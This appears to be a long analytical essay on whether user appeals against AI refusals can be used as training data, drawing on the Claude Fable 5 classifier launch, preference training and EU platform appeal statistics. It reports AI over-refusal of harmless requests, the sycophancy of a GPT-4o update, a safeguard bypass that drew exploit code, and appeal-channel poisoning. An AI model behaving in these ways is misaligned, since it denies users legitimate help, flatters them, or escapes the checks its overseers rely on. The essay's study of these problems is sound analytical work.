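# Using User Appeals Against AI Refusals as Training Data

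## Refusals, appeals and the case for learning from them

Companies that offer AI models to the public build them to refuse some requests. A model may explain how vaccines work and repair software, but it should not help someone grow a pathogen or write malware. A refusal is any outcome in which the system withholds the requested help. The model may decline in its own words, a separate filter may block the request, or the service may pass the request to a weaker model.

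Some refusals are mistakes, and the user is often the first to know. An appeal is a user's request that the company reconsider a particular refusal. The user who files it is the appellant, the person or model that decides it is the reviewer, and a decision in the appellant's favour, whatever the reason, is a reversal. A company that keeps its reversals has a set of examples that appear to show where the system was wrong, and the obvious next step is to train on them. But a system trained this way might learn to give way to people who persist, mislead or organise, without getting better at telling good requests from bad ones.

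There is little direct evidence on user appeals against AI refusals. Most of the available numbers are about banned accounts and removed social media posts, which are different kinds of decision from a refusal.

### Three places where help stops

A developer can withhold help at three points: the model's training, the filters around the model, and the user's account. The *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) from Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, gives an overview of all three.

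Anthropic trains Claude on a written set of principles that it calls a constitution, and human trainers review the model's responses and reinforce the better and safer ones over thousands of rounds. When a model trained this way declines a request, it generates the refusal as it would any other sentence, and the refusal isn't tied to a numbered rule. A user who appeals can therefore argue only that the refusal departs from what the developer wants, and the developer usually has to retrain the model to make a lasting correction.

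A classifier is a smaller model that reads requests or outputs and flags those in a restricted category. Anthropic runs several at once, each for a particular kind of harm. Users have more grounds to appeal a classifier block, because they can argue that the request fell outside the category or that the company defined the category too broadly. The cause of the block may still be hard to find. On one recent model, the classifiers also read stored memory, search results and connected files, so text the user never typed can trigger them.

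Action against an account is based on a pattern of conduct, and there are established procedures for appealing it. Anthropic gives banned users an appeal form, lets members of a paused organisation request a review, and takes complaints about warnings by email. OpenAI accepts appeals against warnings, temporary suspensions and account closures, and commits to reversing the enforcement action if an appeal succeeds (*Transparency & content moderation*, 2026). None of the company pages on these procedures describes an appeal against a single refused request.

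Restoring an account settles the matter for one user without changing any model. A reviewer who agrees that a refusal was wrong can do much less for the user, who usually no longer needs the answer. The same request will probably be refused again unless the company changes the classifier or the model. So appeals against refusals do little good unless someone learns from them.

### Two errors that trade off

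A refusal is wrongful if the developer's policy, correctly applied to what the system could see, did not require it, and an answer is wrongful if the policy, correctly applied, required a refusal. A better classifier can reduce both errors, but at any given level of classifier skill, reducing one means accepting more of the other.

A developer that fears a catastrophe can annoy many honest people by refusing harmless requests and still be reasoning correctly. Suppose a classifier assigns each request a probability *p* of being harmful. Let *c* be the damage done by refusing a harmless request and *H* the damage done by answering a harmful one. Refusing does less expected damage whenever *pH* > (1 − *p*)*c*, or equivalently *p* > *c*/(*c* + *H*). If *H* is 999 times *c*, the developer should refuse any request with more than a one in 1,000 chance of being harmful. Right at that threshold,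 999 of every 1,000 refused requests are harmless.

### How a correction enters training

Developers shape much of a model's behaviour through preference training. They collect preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same request with the better one marked. They then fit a reward model, a second model that scores responses, so that preferred responses tend to score higher. In a common version, the predicted chance that people prefer response A to response B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. Finally, they adjust the main model to produce high-scoring responses. Some methods skip the reward model and train on the pairs directly.

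A reversed refusal fits this format easily. The request stays the same, the refusal becomes the worse response and a helpful answer becomes the better one. Correcting a classifier is even simpler, since the developer moves the request from the "flag" examples to the "allow" examples and retrains it.

Both procedures change the numerical weights that govern how the system handles every request, rather than storing an exception for one. A correction therefore spreads to similar requests, and the developer only partly controls which requests count as similar. So a few decided appeals can alter the refusal policy, meaning the written rules, training and filter settings that together determine what the system refuses.

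### Claude Fable 5, June to September 2026

The best-documented recent dispute over refusals began on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. The company gave a small group of vetted partners the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, under the name Mythos 5. For everyone else, it added classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (the extraction of a model's abilities to train a competitor). Flagged requests went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and users got a notice. Anthropic reported that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. It also said that most biology and chemistry requests would go to the older model for now, because it preferred releasing early with overly broad safeguards to releasing later with precise ones.

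Complaints arrived within a day. Claburn (2026) collected several for The Register in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that the classifier fired on the first turn of essentially every session on his account, including one where he had typed only "hello!". The immunologist Derya Unutmaz found that the word "cancer" triggered it. Another user could not get help editing a résumé for a job in application security. *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that a writer at the newsletter Understanding AI asked "What is protein?" and got the weaker model. The same question worked normally by the time the newsletter published the article.

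Security workers had similar trouble. Varin Khera, of the firm SECStrike.ai, told SecurityWeek that terms central to routine defensive work, such as CVEs (catalogue entries for publicly known software flaws), often triggered the fallback. In a letter reported by CyberScoop, security researchers called the model's guardrails notoriously oversensitive. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, described the safeguards as "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

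Khera mistook the 5% for a false positive rate. It was the share of sessions in which a classifier fired, rightly or wrongly. On average, then, at most 5% of sessions included a false positive, but the figure doesn't show what proportion of the blocks were mistakes. An average over all users also doesn't reflect the experience of a disease modeller whose every session triggers the classifier.

On 12 June the US government placed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had prompted the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everybody. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work,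 and that much weaker models could find the same flaws. The company still trained a new cyber classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Fable 5 returned with this classifier on 1 July and refused more requests as a result, three weeks after security workers had complained of too many refusals.

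The restrictions loosened later in the summer. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a rewritten biology classifier that cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* promised users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, around 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards. Part of that drop came from Anthropic's decision to let Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, which had been off limits. Requests for penetration testing, exploit generation and scanning compiled programs for flaws still go to the older models. Because the count of interventions reflects both corrected mistakes and relaxed rules, outsiders can't tell how much each contributed to the drop.

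### Reporting a mistaken block

Some users objected by filing public bug reports on the code-hosting site GitHub, as Famulare did. The official route for Fable 5 is a "Send feedback" control. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* recommends it to people whose blocked request seems unrelated to the restricted subjects, or whose legitimate work keeps getting blocked, and states that such reports "help us narrow and improve these safeguards". People with a professional need could also apply for verified access, which gives wider permissions to users whose identity and purpose the company has checked.

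Anthropic had made much the same offer with an earlier model. *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* concerns classifiers with the far narrower target of assistance with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic acknowledged that these filters also flagged innocent material, and that encoded text and even git commit hashes (strings that identify versions of a program) could trigger them. Developers who thought a block was wrong could write to API support, and Anthropic said their feedback would improve the filters' accuracy.

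None of this is quite an appeal, because users can submit a complaint through a feedback control without any promise that someone will decide it. Anthropic has not said how many reports it received, how many it agreed with or which changes they led to. In its account of the biology rewrite, the company lists the components as a revised set of rules, comments from internal and external experts, and new training data. It mentions user feedback at the end, as something it hopes will continue. It is plausible that reports help, but the only evidence is the company's word.

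Anthropic did have the data needed for proper review. At launch, it required all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to be kept for 30 days, partly to find and reduce false positives, but it ruled out using that data to train new Claude models. The retained traffic could therefore be used to correct the classifiers, but not Claude's own trained refusals.

### Blocked on purpose

Many of the Fable 5 blocks were deliberate. Anthropic sorts requests from clearly benign, through ambiguous, to clearly harmful. It wants the classifier to block harmful and ambiguous requests, but it also has the classifier block some that are probably benign and have only a small chance of being harmful. The company calls this additional band the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any previous launch.

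The margin gives the company more confidence that it blocks every harmful request, which matters because answering a harmful request is worse than refusing a harmless one. It also limits the harm from jailbreaks, the tricks that people use to get past safeguards. A minor jailbreak may get a user only slightly past the boundary, where, if the margin is wide, the requests are harmless anyway. Anthropic classes the Amazon finding as a jailbreak of this kind. If that is right, the episode was a wrongful answer, since the policy called for a block, but it did almost no harm.

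The margin makes appeals harder to judge, and Anthropic uses the term "false positive" in two ways. The system card for Fable 5.1, the technical document published with the model, defines false positives as uses that "the classifier is not intended to block", which excludes everything in the margin. Anthropic's August post on biology applies the term to very low-risk requests inside the margin.

Blocking "hello!" was a wrongful refusal on any reading, but blocking "What is protein?" in June probably was not, though it looks absurd, because Anthropic had intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. The company already believed the question was harmless, so a user who proves this may have a good argument against the policy but has not shown that the refusal violated it.

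### What developers publish about appeals

Anthropic's published appeal figures concern banned accounts. Between January and June 2026, the company banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Users filed roughly one appeal for every 29 bans, and about 11% of appeals succeeded. For the second half of 2024, Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) gives 1.1 million bans, 36,000 appeals and 1,500 overturned bans, a success rate of about 4%. Bans rose nearly eightfold from the second half of 2025, when Anthropic counted 1.45 million. The success rate may have risen because faster banning produced more mistakes, because reviewers became more generous, or because a different sort of user began to appeal, but the totals are not enough to determine which.

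Appeals against account bans are also a poor guide to refusals. Anthropic bans people for opening an account from an unsupported country, among other reasons. An appeal against that kind of ban depends on where the person lives, so its outcome doesn't show whether a model should have answered a question about viruses.

OpenAI's public reporting has the same gap. Its *Trust & transparency* page gives figures for government requests for user data and reports of child sexual abuse material. The company reports complaints about moderation decisions in data templates filed under EU law, according to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*. In the filing for 2024, the ChatGPT portion covers only account terminations for content violations and the moderation of particular features, and OpenAI notes that a human agent reviews appeals against terminations. Neither company's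 transparency page gives the outcome of any appeal against a refusal.

### A hospice nurse asks about a fatal dose

The following invented case is hard in several ways. A hospice nurse is concerned that a patient's relatives may have been doubling the tablets of a common painkiller, and she wants to know how worried to be. She asks a model at what dose the drug becomes fatal, without mentioning her job or the patient, and the model refuses.

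Either the model's training or a classifier could be responsible. Developers train models to be careful with questions that might come from someone at risk of suicide. Fable 5 also kept sending some subjects, including toxicology, to a weaker model after the August rewrite, even though the rewrite was meant to give healthcare professionals more support with clinical tasks. Her question is both a toxicology question and a clinical one.

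She appeals, explaining that she is a nurse. The reviewer believes her and reverses the refusal. The decision seems humane, and the information is in any clinical reference book, so the refusal may have done little to protect anyone. But someone planning suicide or planning to poison a relative might type the same question, and she gave her explanation only after the refusal. The company now has to decide whether to use the reversal to train the model to answer everyone who asks, anyone who claims to be a nurse, or just this nurse, or whether to change nothing.

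### The argument in five premises

The case for training on appeals looks strong at first. Users run into failures that no developer would think to test for, such as a refusal when a disease modeller says hello, and they report them for free. Checking a random sample of millions of conversations costs money, most of it spent on cases where nothing went wrong, whereas an appeal identifies a refusal that a user cared enough to dispute. But the argument holds only if five things are true.

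1. A reversal shows that the refusal was wrong. The reviewer did not reverse it out of kindness, or because of facts that the system never had, or because the policy had changed in the meantime.
2. The reversed cases represent the mistakes that matter. If the people who appeal differ from the people who shrug and leave, training will repair the appellants' problems and neglect everyone else's.
3. Nobody can win a reversal by persistence or rhetoric. A fifth attempt at the same appeal, or a more moving letter, should fare no better than a plain first request on the same facts.
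4. Nobody can flood the channel. A group that files thousands of appeals, true or false, should not be able to move the refusal policy by weight of numbers. Supplying false data or feedback in order to change how a trained model behaves is known as poisoning.
5. The correction spreads only to requests that deserve it. Training on one reversed case will change the handling of others, and those others should be ones that the policy would also have the system answer.

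These premises fail in different ways. Careless reviewer errors in both directions make the training data noisier, but much of that noise may cancel out with enough cases. Errors that appellants deliberately cause do not cancel out, because they all push the model towards answering. If the users who appeal are unrepresentative, the data is biased even when reviewers decide every case correctly, and collecting more of the same data will not remove the bias.

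The last premise is the most problematic because it can fail even when all the others hold. Even if the nurse is truthful, her appeal is typical of many, and her reviewer is careful, training on her question alone would still make the answer available to everyone who asks the same question.

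## What a complaint shows and what a reversal shows

The case for training on appeals is based on the premise that a reversal shows the refusal was wrong. How reliable that premise is depends on what the user did after the refusal and why the reviewer sided with the user.

Most users who dislike a refusal press the thumbs-down button, rephrase the request or leave, which shows only that they were displeased. Some users appeal, and in doing so they also claim that the company got its own rules wrong, although they usually just want the help. Reviewers decide some of these appeals, and only a decided appeal includes a judgment by somebody who has, at least in principle, compared the request with the policy.

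Decided appeals are scarce, so companies have an obvious reason to train on users' reactions, which are plentiful. The evidence on reactions comes from chatbot users, and some of it directly concerns refusals. The evidence on decided appeals comes almost entirely from cases involving social media posts, online shops and banned accounts.

### Reactions in chat logs

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, searched for feedback in two public collections of chatbot conversations. WildChat holds the chat logs of people who agreed to share them in exchange for free access to OpenAI's GPT models. LMSYS-chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better reply. The researchers looked for feedback in what users wrote next, not in buttons or votes. They sorted this feedback into praise and four kinds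 of complaint: rephrasing the request, saying the response was wrong, saying how to fix it, and asking for something it had left out.

Researchers labelled 109 conversations by hand, checking every user turn after the first for feedback. In the later turns of long conversations, more than half of the messages contained feedback, and very little of it was praise. For a larger analysis, they used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to label the messages. Compared with the hand labels, about 61% of the messages it marked as feedback were feedback, and it found only 36% of all the feedback. A company that mines its logs this way gets an unreliable list of unhappy users and still has to find out why they were unhappy.

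Refusals explained little of the users' unhappiness. The researchers took three kinds of turns from both the LMSYS and WildChat collections: turns that drew praise, turns that drew complaints and random turns. They sampled 1,000 turns from each of the six resulting groups and counted the refusals among the model's responses. Refusals made up around 2.5% of responses in LMSYS and under 1% in WildChat, and the share was about the same for all three kinds of turns. One possible reason is that people leave after a refusal, which this method can't detect because it needs a next message. Either way, a developer who treated complaints as a sign of excessive refusal would spend most of the effort on ordinary bad answers.

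Praise was a worse guide than complaint. The prompts that led to praise scored slightly higher for toxicity than the others, and in the LMSYS data they were also the vaguest and least demanding. When the researchers read these conversations, they found users thanking models for not refusing improper requests, and jailbreakers encouraging models to go further. In those conversations, users are praising answers the model should not have given, and a developer who rewards those answers trains the model to comply with improper requests.

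Liu and colleagues also trained models on the feedback. The simplest method pushes a model towards responses that users praised and away from responses they criticised. Using this method with the LMSYS data did not change the score of Vicuna-7B, a small open model, on a test of short questions, and it lowered the model's score on a test of longer, harder questions from 26.0 to 21.3. Another small model, Mistral-7B, improved on both tests.

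The researchers then tried using the content of the complaints. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the criticised responses, either with the user's complaint or from scratch, and trained the small models on the rewrites. With WildChat data, including the complaint raised Vicuna's score on the short questions (6.86 against 6.38) but lowered it on the long ones (23.4 against 28.0). Mistral's score on the long questions fell from 51.7 to 31.8. The researchers suspect that a model trained to guess at unstated wishes follows clear instructions less closely. Both tests measure general helpfulness, so they don't show how refusals would change, but there's little reason to expect raw complaints to work better for refusals.

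### How users vote on refusals

Votes on Chatbot Arena give more direct evidence. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analyzed 49,938 comparisons in which a user asked one question and judged two responses. He labelled 3,500 responses by hand and used them to train a classifier to distinguish refusals on ethical or safety grounds from those based on a stated lack of ability or information. It labelled 88% of held-out examples correctly.

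Ordinary responses won 36% of their comparisons, with the rest split between losses and ties. Refusals for lack of ability won 16%, and refusals on ethical grounds won 8%. When the competing model answered the question, ethical refusals won 4%.

A model can learn from votes which refusals are wrongful only if voters dislike those refusals much more than correct ones. Pasch ran the refused prompts through OpenAI's moderation filter, which checks for categories such as violence, hate and illegal activity, and it flagged 30% of them. Ethical refusals won 11% of comparisons on flagged prompts and 7% on unflagged ones, so voters were somewhat more tolerant of refusals on flagged prompts. But excluding ties, about 80% of votes still went against the refusal on flagged prompts, compared with about 89% on unflagged ones. A model trained on these votes would learn to answer in both cases.

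Votes also depend on how a refusal is written. Among ethical refusals, one standard deviation of extra length was associated with a win rate nine percentage points higher. It is good to explain a refusal properly, but doing so doesn't affect whether the model should have refused.

The 11% and 7% figures are not win rates for correct and wrongful refusals, because the filter only roughly approximates a refusal policy. Some flagged prompts deserve an answer, and some unflagged ones don't. The figures also come from Arena visitors, who are there to test models, and many of them probably enjoy seeing what they can get.

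### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI used users' reactions in training an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and finished releasing it on 25 April 2025. The updated model was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

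OpenAI trains such a model on several reward signals, and their relative weights shape the result. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI still considers this signal often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user feedback probably made the shift worse because it can favour agreeable responses. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI called its assessment early, so the clicks are one suspected cause among several. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, emphasised that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

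OpenAI's checks before the launch also failed to catch the problem. It tried the update on a small group of users and measured their response partly by the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The results looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and relied on the users' response. A model that has learned to please people will do well on a test of whether people are pleased. A company that trained on appeals and then judged the result by a fall in appeals would make the same mistake.

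The episode wasn't about refusals, but pressure towards agreeableness would probably reduce correct and wrongful refusals alike, because refusing is among the least agreeable things a model can do. User reactions can help a developer decide which conversations to read, but they don't replace reading them.

### Five causes of reversal

A decided appeal avoids this problem if the reviewer applies the policy. But reviewers reverse decisions for at least five reasons, only one of which is that the refusal was wrong when the system made it.

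In the clearest case, the reviewer looks at only the information the system had, applies the policy in force at the time and finds no ground for refusing. This is an error on the original record, and Fable 5's block on "hello!" would be an example. Because the refusal was wrongful, the developer can safely turn it into a preference pair.

The hospice nurse won her appeal by adding an explanation that the system did not have when it refused her question. The reversal is evidence for answering the question when that explanation comes with it, but very weak evidence for answering the question alone.

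Sometimes the policy changes before an appeal is reviewed. A biologist who appealed in June against Fable 5's block on "What is protein?" might have won in August, after Anthropic rewrote the biology rules, even though the block was intentional in June. Such a case is a good training example for the new policy, as long as the developer doesn't count the block as a mistake under the old one.

Reviewers also reverse decisions out of goodwill. They may want to keep a customer, forgive a first offence or avoid an argument over something trivial. Such reversals can be decent and sensible, but training on them teaches the model that the rule doesn't apply, when the reviewer only chose not to enforce it.

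Finally, some appeal bodies decide for the user by default if the company can't or won't produce the file. Nobody has reviewed the original decision in these cases, so the reversal doesn't show whether it was right. The default still seems fair, since users shouldn't lose because a company mislaid its records, and it gives the company a reason to keep them.

### Reversals without a file

In one large set of appeals, default reversals outnumber all other outcomes. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets users contest a platform's decision with the platform itself and then with an independent dispute body, whose rulings don't bind the platform. One such body is Appeals Centre Europe, which handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller services. Its *Transparency Report* covers April 2025 to March 2026. The centre checks whether the platform's decision was consistent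 with the platform's own policies, which is close to the test for a wrongful refusal. If the platform doesn't send the disputed content within 30 days, the centre may decide for the user by default.

| Outcome | Decisions | Share of all decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Upheld after review | 1,193 | 12% |
| Reversed after review | 1,714 | 17% |
| Reversed by default | 7,378 | 72% |

The platforms lost 9,092 of 10,285 decisions (88%). In the cases where the centre saw the content, they lost 1,714 of 2,907 (59%). Most of those reviewed cases were complaints that a platform had left a harmful post online, which is the opposite mistake from a refusal. Removed posts are a closer parallel to refusals, and for these the platforms lost 52% of reviewed cases, or about 84% when defaults are included.

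The problem is worst for account suspensions, which make up roughly 5,000 of the defaults. The centre received the content in fewer than 150 suspension cases and reversed 35% of those. With the defaults included, users won about 98% of suspension cases.

We can apply the preference formula from the previous section to these figures by treating each dispute as a pair, "lift the restriction" against "keep it". A reward model that can't tell one dispute from another would learn the difference in scores that best reproduces the overall split, which is the natural logarithm of wins divided by losses. For all decisions, the difference is ln(9,092/1,193), or about 2.0 in favour of lifting. For reviewed decisions, it is ln(1,714/1,193), or about 0.4. For suspensions, the reviewed cases give about −0.6, in favour of keeping the restriction, but adding the default decisions changes the difference to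 nearly +4, in favour of lifting it.

A real reward model can distinguish between disputes, but that may not help. It would learn which features predict that the user wins, and the best predictors would be those associated with the platform not supplying the disputed content. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 disputes over Facebook and Instagram suspensions. A model trained on all the outcomes would therefore learn that Meta's suspensions are nearly always wrong, when the outcomes mainly reflect how rarely Meta supplied the content.

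These figures also allow a rough estimate of the false reversal rate, the share of reversals in which the original decision was correct under the policy. If the default cases were like the reviewed ones overall, about 41% of them, or some 3,000, would be false reversals, a third of all reversals. If each type of default case resembled the reviewed cases of its own type, the share would be nearly half. Both estimates assume that the centre's reviewers were always right and that the files it received were typical. The second assumption is doubtful because the platforms determined which files arrived. They sometimes said they couldn't find the content, sent only the user's profile text, or argued that the dispute fell outside the law. If a platform mostly sent files for cases it expected to win, its decisions would look better than they were.

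User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, shows the same pattern with a smaller gap. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that it found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded proceedings but in 72.1% of those where it reviewed the substance. Among disputes over restricted content where it expected the platform to supply the material, it decided 66% on the basis that information was missing, nearly always in the user's favor.

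User Rights also shows how hard it can be to identify why a platform reversed a decision. In 35.8% of its completed cases, the platform reversed its decision after seeing the user's explanation and before any ruling. The reversal would look the same to an outsider whether the platform had spotted its own error, learned something new, or decided that the case wasn't worth contesting, especially as platforms pay for these proceedings.

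Even a reversal made after review can be based on only part of the record. In a suspension case, Appeals Centre Europe asks for the last piece of content that supposedly broke the rules. One Romanian user, suspended from TikTok for hate speech, won because that post didn't degrade anyone from a protected group. This settles whether the post broke the rule, but when a platform has acted on a pattern of conduct, a reviewer who sees only the last item may reverse a decision that the whole history would support.

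AI companies could easily end up with missing files too. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, and Appeals Centre Europe takes 65 days on average to decide a dispute. Unless the company preserves a conversation when the user appeals, a reviewer who takes that long might have only the user's account of it.

### Why reversal rates are not error rates

The DSA has produced far more data on appeals to the platforms. Users have appealed 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' internal systems, and the platforms have reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). In the first half of 2025, 99% of moderation decisions enforced the platforms' own terms rather than the law, so they resemble refusals somewhat more than one might expect.

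The figures behind the average vary enormously. Kieran Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* compiles the platforms' own filings for the second half of 2025 and counts partial reversals as reversals.

| Service | Complaints | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Snapchat | 131,000 | 11.8% |
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| Amazon | 427,000 | 67.1% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
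| SHEIN | 515,000 | 93.5% |

The reversal rate is the percentage of complaints that lead to a reversal, not the percentage of all decisions that were wrong. Maynard calls it the closest thing the DSA offers to a self-graded error rate, but the table doesn't show that SHEIN is wrong about ten times as often as YouTube, only that its reversal rate is about ten times as high.

How accurate a service's moderation looks can depend heavily on whether reversals are counted as a share of closed appeals or of all moderation actions. According to Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025), users appealed fewer than 0.07% of Google Shopping's automated moderation actions in the first half of 2025. Google reversed its decision in 71% of the appeals it closed, which came to fewer than 0.05% of all those actions.

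Neither figure is the error rate, which is *qw*₁ + (1 − *q*)*w*₀, where *q* is the share of actions that users appeal, *w*₁ is the share of appealed actions that were wrong, and *w*₀ is the share of unappealed actions that were wrong. For Google Shopping, *q* is below 0.0007, so even if every appealed action had been a mistake, the first term would add less than 0.07 percentage points. The error rate therefore depends almost entirely on *w*₀, which appeals don't measure.

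To measure an error rate, someone has to check decisions whether or not users complained about them. For Google Maps, people evaluated a random sample of user contributions, and Google compared their judgments with the automated decisions. The system was right 88% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 81% to 92%. Accuracy ranged from 72% for Maltese to 94% for Greek and Norwegian. The resulting error rate includes wrongly approved contributions as well as wrongly rejected ones, and it assumes that the human evaluators were correct. The DSA also distinguishes error rates from complaint outcomes. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* explains that platforms must report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation in addition to the outcomes of complaints.

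For late 2025, TikTok put the precision of its automated enforcement at 97.6%, as Social Media Today reported, and it reversed its decision in 46.2% of complaints. Both figures can be true if people mostly complain when they have a case. But the reversals come to about 7.1 million, more than 6% of the 112 million items TikTok removed, which is well above the 2.4% error rate that 97.6% precision implies. Some complaints probably concerned things other than removed items, and some reversals probably weren't findings of error, but the totals don't show how many.

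The mix of causes probably also differs between services. A shop that loses a listing because of a missing price or a broken page can fix the problem and ask again. The platform would then restore the listing and might count this as a reversal, even though its first decision was right. This may explain part of the very high reversal rates at marketplaces, though the published figures can't confirm it. YouTube's low rate could come from careful first decisions, strict reviewers or weak complaints (it issued 1.5 million suspensions for unfounded complaints in the same half-year).

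Comparisons over time are also unreliable. Google Shopping's rate appears to have risen from 71% to 90.3% within a year, but the earlier figure covers appeals against automated actions, counting appeals closed within the period, and the later one comes from a new reporting template. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026) notes that platforms previously used different formats, labels and categories.

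Defaults affect the independent bodies' totals too. Maynard finds that platforms lost 85.5% of the 7,770 out-of-court disputes decided in late 2025, and suggests that stronger cases are more likely to reach that stage or that platforms review their own decisions too generously. Missing files are a third explanation, and probably a major one, given the figures from Appeals Centre Europe and User Rights.

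### Anthropic's ban appeals

Anthropic's figures on account bans are the closest an AI developer has come to publishing this kind of data. They cover four six-month periods, and the middle two show how abrupt the recent change was.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals per 100 bans | Reversals per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
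| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6 |

For a year and a half, about 3% or 4% of appeals succeeded. In the last period, the success rate tripled, and Anthropic reversed about 25 times as many bans as in the period before. The share of banned users who appealed hardly changed, so a general rise in willingness to appeal can't explain the increase, although the people appealing may have been different.

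A rise in reversals could come from less accurate bans, more generous reviewers, different appellants, new facts supplied on appeal, or a relaxed rule that let people back in. The grounds for enforcement may also have changed. In August 2025, Anthropic described its enforcement as a response to breaches of its Usage Policy. By January 2026, it also listed its terms of service and its policy on supported regions. New evidence, such as proof of residence, could overturn a ban over location.

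Anthropic does not publish the cause of any of these reversals, so a developer with only the totals could not use any of the 42,000 as training labels.

### The record a label needs

To turn a decided appeal into a label, a developer has to separate two questions: whether the refusal was correct at the time, given the policy and the information available to the system, and what should happen now. An ordinary appeals process only has to settle the second question, so it may never record an answer to the first.

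The original record has to include everything the classifiers read. A reviewer who sees only the user's message may call a block absurd when something in a connected file triggered it. The developer also needs to know whether the model or a classifier withheld the help, in order to correct the right one.

The record should include the policy version and the specific rule applied. The DSA requires platforms to cite a law or a term of service when they restrict content, and AI companies could do the same for classifier blocks. For a refusal that comes from the model's training, the reviewer would have to name the part of the policy that applies. The record should also show whether the request fell inside a deliberate safety margin. Otherwise the developer may mistake an intended block for a malfunction.

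Recording an appeal only as "reversed" can also leave out what the right response was. A Czech photographer appealed to Appeals Centre Europe after Facebook removed an artistic nude with the nipples blurred. The centre found that the photo complied with Meta's rules and recommended restoring it for adults only. An AI can also respond partway between refusing and answering in full, such as by giving a general explanation without the dangerous detail. A label with only the options "refuse" and "answer" can't record that.

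The nurse's appeal shows what a complete record might contain. Suppose the policy told the system to withhold information about fatal doses unless something in the conversation suggested a professional purpose.

| Field | Entry in the nurse's case |
|---|---|
| Everything the system could see | One question about a fatal dose; no memory, files or earlier messages |
| Source of the refusal | A classifier, with its version, score and threshold |
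| Policy in force | The version on that date, the rule on fatal doses, and whether the safety margin applied |
| Material added on appeal | Her statement that she is a hospice nurse with a patient at risk; nobody has checked it |
| Finding on the original record | Refusal correct |
| Outcome and its cause | Reversed because of new evidence |
| Policy at the time of review | Unchanged |
| Right response | To the original question, general safety advice; to the question with her explanation, the clinical answer |
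| Reviewer | Who decided, what they saw, how sure they were, and whether another reviewer disagreed |

If the developer keeps only the word "reversed", this case becomes a preference pair that rewards telling anyone who asks what dose is fatal. If the developer also keeps the other fields, they can keep the refusal as the right response to the bare question and treat the longer request as a separate example. The value of that example depends on whether the nurse was telling the truth.

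## Who appeals, and the mistakes nobody appeals

A developer with a complete record of appeals could still know very little about the refusals that nobody appealed, which are probably the great majority. Even users banned by Anthropic, who have lost far more than a single answer, appeal only about 3.5% of bans. Users also have no reason to appeal when the system helps them with something it should have refused.

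There are no public statistics on who appeals AI refusals. The available data are about social media posts and account bans, and the theory comes mostly from medicine, criminal justice and machine learning.

### Labels that depend on earlier decisions

Data have selective labels when people know the right answer only for the cases that someone chose to have checked. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) sets out the problem, with bail as its main example. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that if a judge keeps a defendant in jail before trial, nobody finds out whether that person would have missed the court date or committed another crime. Courts' risk-assessment tools are supposed to predict those outcomes, so they have to learn from defendants whom judges released.

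Medical statisticians have studied a closely related problem, verification bias, since at least 1983 (Begg and Greenes), according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026). A common example is the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only for men whose result is above a threshold, such as 4 ng/ml, so they know little about how many men below it have cancer.

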